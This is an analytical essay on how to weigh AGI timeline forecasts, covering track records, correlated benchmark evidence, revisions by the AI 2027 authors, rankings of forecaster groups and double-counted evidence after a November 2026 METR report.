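When AI progress is fast, habitual optimism can look like skill. Suppose a skilled forecaster correctly predicts 80% of fast years and 80% of slow years, while an optimist predicts a fast year every time. If a listener can't tell which type a forecaster is, and the forecaster correctly predicts a fast year, the listener should think he is slightly more likely to be an optimist, because an optimist was certain to be right and a skilled forecaster had only an 80% chance. After two fast years in a row, the gap widens to 100% against 64%. A single slow year would be far more informative, since an optimist is sure to miss it.

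Fast years do count against people who predicted slow ones. They reduce trust in the pessimist without showing which of the others has skill.

AI has not had a slow year recently, but Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, also covered things that changed slowly. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Collier (2026) points out that he foresaw training runs costing over $100 million, models that work for longer before answering, and a boom in AI assistants in 2026. Kokotajlo also predicted that AI would not raise GDP growth by 2026, which a reflexive optimist probably would not have written.

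Some of the essay's other predictions were too fast. Kokotajlo expected new chip factories to end the chip shortage by 2024 and AI propaganda to split the internet into separate political camps. He now says he overestimated the factories and was probably wrong about the propaganda. He also told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years." His method was to ask what the obvious next use of existing technology would be. Reasoning like this can get the order of developments right without showing how long each will take, which a forecaster needs to know to date AGI.

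### Ten results that count as fewer than two

Even a forecaster who gets ten benchmarks right has provided less evidence than the number suggests, since one strong new model can raise all ten scores at once. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size. If *n* results each have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if they were independent. The results therefore carry as much information as this many independent ones:

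*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten questions with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent questions. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. A thousand would be worth only about 1.7, because the result can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

Suppose a listener thinks two forecasters are equally likely to be the better one, and each of ten results favors the first by a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 58, and the listener should be 98% sure that the first is better. If the results are correlated and the effective sample size is 1.6, the combined ratio is only about 1.9, and the listener should be about 65% sure.

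The correlation of 0.6 between forecasters' errors is an assumption. Epoch AI describes performance on FrontierMath and OSWorld as "quite correlated" with performance on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five depend on one underlying ability. But forecasters' errors were more varied. AI Digest's respondents guessed too high on SWE-Bench Verified and too low on Cybench in the same year. If the errors had a correlation of only 0.2, ten questions would be worth 3.6 independent ones. At either correlation, a long list of benchmarks provides much less independent evidence about a forecaster than its length suggests, and questions about laundry robots or hydrogen prices would add more than another coding test.

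### What benchmarks and revenue leave out

Benchmarks may not measure the remaining obstacles to AGI. RE-Bench, for instance, gives a model a well-defined problem with quick feedback, while a researcher at a lab works with millions of lines of code and several projects at once. A forecaster could therefore predict every RE-Bench score correctly and still misjudge when AI will replace that researcher.

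*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest task AI can complete, extrapolated from benchmarks, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were above 110.

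A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it does not by itself rule out short timelines. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated in April 2026 for benchmark tasks, five doublings would take 20 months. The gap is stronger evidence against short timelines if the length of real tasks is growing more slowly, as Naam reports it did at OpenAI between June and October. But four months at one company is a short period to project from in either direction.

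AI's small effects on jobs and economic output are harder to interpret. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected little change by now. People with early AGI dates and people with late ones both predicted this, so it gives almost no reason to prefer either group. Many who expect AGI soon think AI will automate AI research before it transforms the rest of the economy, so they would expect small effects until shortly before AGI. AI can, however, come close to solving FrontierMath without changing the economy much. This is a reason for caution in using the benchmark to predict when AI will outperform professionals in every office job, as LEAP's definition requires.

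Revenue complicates both sides' arguments. Customers pay for useful work, so revenue avoids some of the faults of benchmarks, and it has grown faster than even the bullish respondents expected. But customers may be paying for help with the easier parts of their jobs, and a company could earn hundreds of billions of dollars from that without solving the harder parts.

Forecasters can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for decades-long timelines partly because he gives benchmarks less weight as evidence of progress toward AGI than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date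 for full automation is 2040. Their records on benchmark questions couldn't settle that disagreement, because much of it is about what the benchmarks mean.

### Whether accurate forecasters share a view of the long run

If skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, the forecasters who are most accurate on short-range questions should tend to agree about the distant future. The XPT's organizers planned to check whether they do.

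The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers, then compared each group's forecasts of existential risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-run views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so a listener could not have used short-range accuracy to decide whether to believe the optimists or the pessimists.

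This counts against the simple argument that a good record earns trust, but it doesn't show that records are worthless. The institute measured what accurate forecasters believed about the long run, and nobody knows yet whether those beliefs were right. The accuracy scores also depend a lot on luck. Suppose only a quarter of the variation in them reflected lasting skill. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-run views would then appear as 0.15. That is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from zero in a sample of 169 people, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

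The result also concerns views about danger rather than dates, and two people who both expect AGI in 2035 can disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI. A footnote in Epoch AI's review contains a test much closer to AGI timing, comparing respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The early group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the late group +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small could easily be chance (*p* = 0.39).

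The early group had given higher benchmark forecasts, and the results fell close to the overall median, so the early group probably overestimated by about as much as the others underestimated. If AI Digest had run the same comparison on a year when benchmarks rose much faster than expected, the early group would presumably have been more accurate. The results also can't help a reader choose between 2030 and 2060, because 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040. Within that narrow range, one year of benchmark results gave no reason to prefer the earlier dates.

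The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, and one of them is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If it happens, the result will favor the experts by nine to one. If it doesn't, the result will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence. Cautious forecasters can therefore gain very little trust from being right about AGI year after year, and lose a great deal in the year they turn out to be wrong.

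### How the writers of *AI 2027* graded themselves

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with many dated predictions so that it could check them later. The scenario had AI automating coding and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and these developments would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

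The 65% depends on how the group averaged its results. Averaging all fifteen predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which the group considers less informative than AI's abilities, so it averaged within each category first, which lowered its own score to between 58% and 66%. Grouping related predictions also prevents seven correlated results from counting as seven separate successes.

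In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of that increase may come from a change in which predictions were counted. The update left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the scenario's prediction that scores on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85%. They had reached only 74.5%. The update also removed old predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace, so the net effect is unclear. It does report other misses, including a prediction that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

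A high grade for the scenario is not a high grade for the writers' own AGI dates, which were later.

### What revisions reveal

The same writers have published their AGI dates often enough to show how they respond to evidence. The dates below are medians for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the dates up to January 2026. The April dates are calculated from the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

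| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Early timelines models |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; discussion with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with personal adjustments |
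| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Several newspapers exaggerated the move to later dates by comparing the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with a later median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years.

It is a good sign when a forecaster's AGI date has moved both earlier and later over time. Forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it at once, so a long run of moves in one direction suggests that they react too slowly. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. In 2021 he discounted early dates because people drawn to AI safety are selected for believing in them. That selection effect is real, but by his own later judgment the discount now looks far too large. He also attributes one of the moves partly to spending time around people with shorter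 timelines, which is a poor reason unless they gave him new arguments.

The best revisions follow evidence that the forecaster described beforehand. Greenblatt had thought AI might improve extremely fast in 2025, and gave the example of models completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. They did not, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he took this as evidence against the fastest scenarios. He still concluded that progress was faster than before, because the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically.

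The April 2026 revision by Kokotajlo and colleagues mixes such evidence with judgment. New models had kept to the fast trend in task length, and METR had improved its measurements. But Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his estimated rate. Outsiders can't check this judgment, which accounts for more than a third of the roughly year and a half by which he brought forward his date for automated coding.

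How significant a revision is also depends on the width of the forecaster's range. In August 2026, Lifland's 80% range for automated coding ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so a two-year shift in his median hardly contradicts his earlier forecast. Kokotajlo's range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030. Between January and August 2026, his median moved by about two years, from late 2029 to November 2027. That is more than half the width of his range, so either he had seen very strong evidence or his ranges are too narrow.

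Later events support the second explanation. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three ways of extrapolating gave similar dates, although the update conceded that he and his co-authors might have been "subconsciously biased" when they chose the inputs. Within three months, METR reported a speed-up that was very unlikely under his model, and the group brought its dates forward sharply. A surprise that big justifies a big revision, but it should also reduce trust in the method that made it seem so unlikely, including the new dates.

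*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people changing their forecasts after the same report. The many earlier AGI dates given that November therefore mostly reflected a single piece of evidence.

The following year should show more about how these forecasters revise their predictions. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions come true in 2027 but superintelligence does not arrive, Kokotajlo will have to decide whether to move his date by a few months or reconsider how he produced it.

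## How analysts have weighted the groups, and when sources share evidence

People who repeat AGI dates rarely explain how much they trust each source. A few analysts have done so in print, and readers can check their reasons against later events.

### Published rankings

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd compared five groups in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. For each group, he listed strengths and weaknesses and estimated the year by which it gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving.

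| Group | 25% chance by | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders (January 2025) | 2026 | See the next systems first; most right recently | Selection; reasons to hype; no forecasting expertise; too optimistic in the past |
| Published AI researchers (2023) | About 2032 | Understand the technology; less selection | No forecasting expertise; inconsistent answers, some already proved wrong |
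| Metaculus users (January 2025) | 2027 | Skilled at near-term forecasts; interested in AI | Drawn to the question by that interest; skill may not carry over |
| XPT superforecasters (2022) | 2047 | Skilled at near-term forecasts | Know less about AI; answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety (2023) | About 2029 | Excellent record; know more about AI | More inclined to think AI matters; skill may not carry over |

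Todd thought it would be a mistake to ignore the lab leaders, but guessed that progress would lag their expectations by perhaps a few years. He was more critical of the researchers, whose median answers gave AI about a 25% chance of being able to do every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. He also thought Metaculus's definition of AGI was too strict in requiring robotic skills and too loose in not requiring long projects or original science.

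He gave every group some weight and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, although many experts expected it much later. He didn't calculate an average, which would have depended heavily on the superforecasters. The five dates average 2032, but only 2028 or 2029 without that group.

For a review of forecasts made mostly in 2022, Epoch AI staff estimated how likely each source was to be well calibrated on AGI, and the team turned their estimates into weights that add up to one. Samotsvety got 0.40, Metaculus 0.23, the researcher Ajeya Cotra 0.17, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky 0.12 and the 2022 survey of AI researchers 0.08. The review rated no lab leaders, probably because it covered only forecasts with detailed explanations and usable probabilities.

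Epoch's weights made little difference. Its combined forecast from people was a 57% chance of AGI by 2050, and equal weights would have given about 53% by the same formula. The choice between people and models mattered far more. The weighted average of the five explicit models Epoch rated was only 27% by 2050, although the team used a different averaging method for them. The staff gave the most weight, 0.50, to Cotra's "biological anchors," which estimates when developers will be able to afford as much computation as it took to produce human intelligence in nature.

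In their review, Sarma and colleagues advise against averaging forecasts because forecasters start from different pictures of how AI develops. "Scaling maximalists" such as Amodei expect more computing power to produce AGI by the early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" such as LeCun think AGI requires new ideas and often expect it in the 2030s to 2050s. "Economic skeptics" may accept an early date but expect the economy to change slowly. Sarma and colleagues recommend testing plans against all three views and deciding in advance what evidence would overturn a late forecast, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This is good advice for planners who can prepare for several futures, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide how likely each one is.

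Some skeptics think every group's date is a guess that carries almost no information. They rightly point out that a prediction of AGI in two years reaches more people than a prediction of AGI next century. But if the dates carry no information, the only consistent answer is a very wide range. A skeptic who puts the chance of AGI before 2033 below 0.1% is claiming to know more than any of the groups.

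All these analysts distrust precise dates, and none found a group with both deep knowledge of AI and a record of forecasting it decades ahead. Todd and Epoch's staff both thought highly of Samotsvety and poorly of the researchers' figures. Later events have mostly supported their view of the researchers, whose forecast for mathematics was far too late. Todd's October 2026 scorecard also strengthens his earlier doubts about superforecasters.

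Epoch's favorite model gave a median date of 2052, which now looks too late. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses with newer data put the central estimate for such models around 2030. Epoch's rule about detailed explanations also excluded Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write one of the more accurate scenarios of AI progress.

### Four rules for choosing whom to believe

A listener who can't weigh every source might defer to people with access to unreleased models. In 2026 this would have worked well for judging the current pace of AI research. Mowshowitz points out that the labs were describing that pace before METR did. The rule's main fault is that people who know about next year's models don't necessarily know about AGI. It also fails when insiders disagree, as Amodei and Sutskever did in 2025.

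Deferring to superforecasters makes sense because they have scored records and little to gain from predicting an early date. Their caution made them more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on AI, and nobody can yet score their forecasts for 2050.

Giving every group some weight, as Todd did, protects a listener against relying on the wrong one, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. But the result depends on how the listener defines the groups. Three of Todd's five groups are forecasters, so equal weights would give forecasters 60% of the total. Merging them into one group would cut their share to a third. An average can also produce a date that nobody has argued for. The midpoint between a lab leader's 2029 and the LEAP panel's 2050 is about 2040, roughly a decade after the leader expects AGI and a decade before the typical panelist does.

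Todd preferred to set testimony aside and reason from trends in AI. A great advantage of this is that readers can check an argument however many people believe it. His main argument has held up so far, since the four drivers of progress he identified in 2025 have all kept working. Yet he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, and OpenAI announced such a solution fifteen months earlier. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this, but none of these rules would easily have picked him out.

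Most listeners know less about AI than Todd, so they should expect to make larger errors when they judge the trends themselves. They would also still rely partly on testimony, because labs and evaluators produce most of the measurements.

Todd also argued that people can act before experts agree. If 30% of experts said an airplane would explode and 70% said it wouldn't, passengers would be foolish to ignore the warning. The comparison supports preparing for early AGI, but how seriously to take the 30% depends on how they reached their view. If they had all relied on the same mechanic's note, their number would matter much less than whether the mechanic was right.

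### When agreement counts only once

Sarma and colleagues call surveys, prediction markets and compute models "independent" approaches, which they think makes their shared shift toward earlier dates stronger evidence. But the people behind one method can read the results of the others, and all of them saw ChatGPT. Their review also cites an "independent" European assessment that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but that assessment reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published both. Sarma and colleagues do warn that companies' spending and their leaders' forecasts can reinforce each other.

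The forecasts on Epoch's list also share evidence. Cotra's personal forecast came from an updated version of her own model, and Karnofsky drew on several models in the review. Samotsvety's dates moved earlier, apparently largely because its members had come to rely more on such models.

Suppose five sources each have a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are badly wrong is about 1 in 3,000. If all five instead rely on one report that has a 20% chance of being badly wrong, that chance is 20%.

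In November 2026, data from one company changed many people's AGI dates within two weeks. METR published its report on Anthropic's internal measurements on November 5. The next day, Cotra, a METR employee who had not seen the unredacted version, called the report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She thanked Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments on her post. Four days later, their group moved its forecasts earlier, mainly because of METR's report.

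In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, Patel (2026) wrote that he now expected superintelligence by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped him research and write the essay. On November 19, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028.

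We can gauge how much separate evidence these people had by asking what they would still believe if METR withdrew its report. Cotra would lose most of her case, because she had mainly worked out what METR's figures implied. Lifland and colleagues would keep some of their extrapolations, but several of those also start from Anthropic's figures. Sentinel's new date adds to METR's finding only to the extent that its forecasters relied on other evidence.

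Patel would keep much more, because his main argument comes from mathematics. AI has become very good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, but mathematicians also want new concepts, which it seldom supplies. AI labs mostly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, so he expects AI's skill at such problems to be even more useful to them. Anyone can examine this argument without a lab's private data, although it doesn't measure how fast any lab is progressing.

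He also cites two company figures. Over the summer, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents to over $7,000. That figure is separate from Anthropic's data, but it measures usage, and the benefit could have grown more slowly. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The August figure is about half the level that Sarma and colleagues suggest as a trigger, if "leading" the work means roughly the same as automating it.

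METR used its own judgment in assessing what Anthropic told it. In May, it had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR's willingness to disagree gives listeners more reason to believe it when it agrees. Its judgment helps protect against Anthropic misreading the data, but protects less well against faults in the data.

The most useful separate evidence came from a critic, Tadepalli, who used a survey of OpenAI's researchers and Google DeepMind's published results on research automation. He thinks DeepMind's results look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic, and both suggest a smaller speed-up. This may only show that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, in which case METR could also be right. Still, someone who has read METR's report learns more from data on two other labs than from another commentator who found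 the report convincing.

Commentators who rely on the same report can still add information by checking its reasoning. If several skilled readers look for a mistake in the public argument and find none, the argument is less likely to contain one. But they can't check the evidence Anthropic removed, and they don't all draw the same conclusion from the rest. Three weeks after the report, Ege Erdil still thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was unlikely.

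### People who belong to two groups

People weighing these sources can also count the same person twice. Anyone who gives weight to both Samotsvety and *AI 2027* partly counts Lifland's opinion twice, because he contributed to both. Epoch's review includes Cotra both as the author of its top-rated model and as an individual forecaster. The review rated Samotsvety's forecast first and the 2022 researcher survey's last, and it received comments from Misha Yagudin of Samotsvety and Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on the survey.

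Former lab staff who become forecasters seem to have both access and skill, but what they learned through that access goes out of date. Whatever Kokotajlo learned at OpenAI about unreleased models is now more than two and a half years old. He may still understand better than most forecasters how the labs make decisions, but for information about current models he depends on METR's report like everyone else.

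The LEAP panel's experts include industry leaders, so its median already reflects some industry opinion. If those members expect AGI sooner than the panel's economists and academics, leaving them out would push the median later than 2050 and widen the gap with the lab leaders. Todd is also on the panel, so he was grading himself when he scored its forecasts. He disclosed this and reported his own misses.

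### Judging one announcement

Suppose that in February 2027 the chief executive of Larkfield, an invented AI lab, claims that its newest internal model can do a week of a research engineer's work unaided, and that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029. By AGI she means a system that can do any job people do at a computer. Before she speaks, a listener gives the first claim a 40% chance of being true and the second a 15% chance.

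She has access to the model, so she knows what it can do, but that access helps her much less with a date almost three years away.

She has an incentive to make both claims, because Larkfield plans to sell shares in April. But customers will discover any exaggeration about the model when it goes on sale in May, whereas nobody can prove her date wrong before 2030.

Predicting when AGI will arrive takes forecasting skill, unlike reporting what a model did last week. She has never published a probability that anyone could score.

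Her answers about the date are not coherent. Asked when AI could replace Larkfield's own lawyers, she says the mid-2030s, although lawyers do most of their work at computers. She describes the model the same way in each interview.

Larkfield's promise to refund customers if the model fails at such work supports the claim about the model. None of the company's decisions would be a mistake if AGI came in 2040.

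Her record is good on Larkfield's own products, where five of her last six claims came true within three months of the deadline. Both of her forecasts about the wider economy missed by more than a year.

The listener then looks for independent support. An outside evaluator confirms the result, but only on tasks that Larkfield chose. Three well-known commentators move their AGI dates earlier, and all three cite her speech.

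The considerations about the speaker all help to estimate how likely she was to make each claim if it was true, and how likely if it was false. The listener therefore shouldn't turn each consideration into a separate likelihood ratio. For the claim about the model, the listener settles on 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4, which raises the claim's estimated probability from 40% to 73%. The evaluator's result is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises the probability to 84%. For the claim about the date, the listener settles on 90% and 80%, a ratio of only 1.125.

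The model's existence is also evidence about when AGI will arrive. The listener thinks such a model would exist by now in 70% of the cases where AGI arrives by the end of 2029, and in 35% of the others. The listener is 84% sure that it exists, which raises the chance of AGI by then from 15% to 23%, and her date raises it to 25%. The commentators add nothing, but if the listener had treated each of them as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the estimate would have been 53%.
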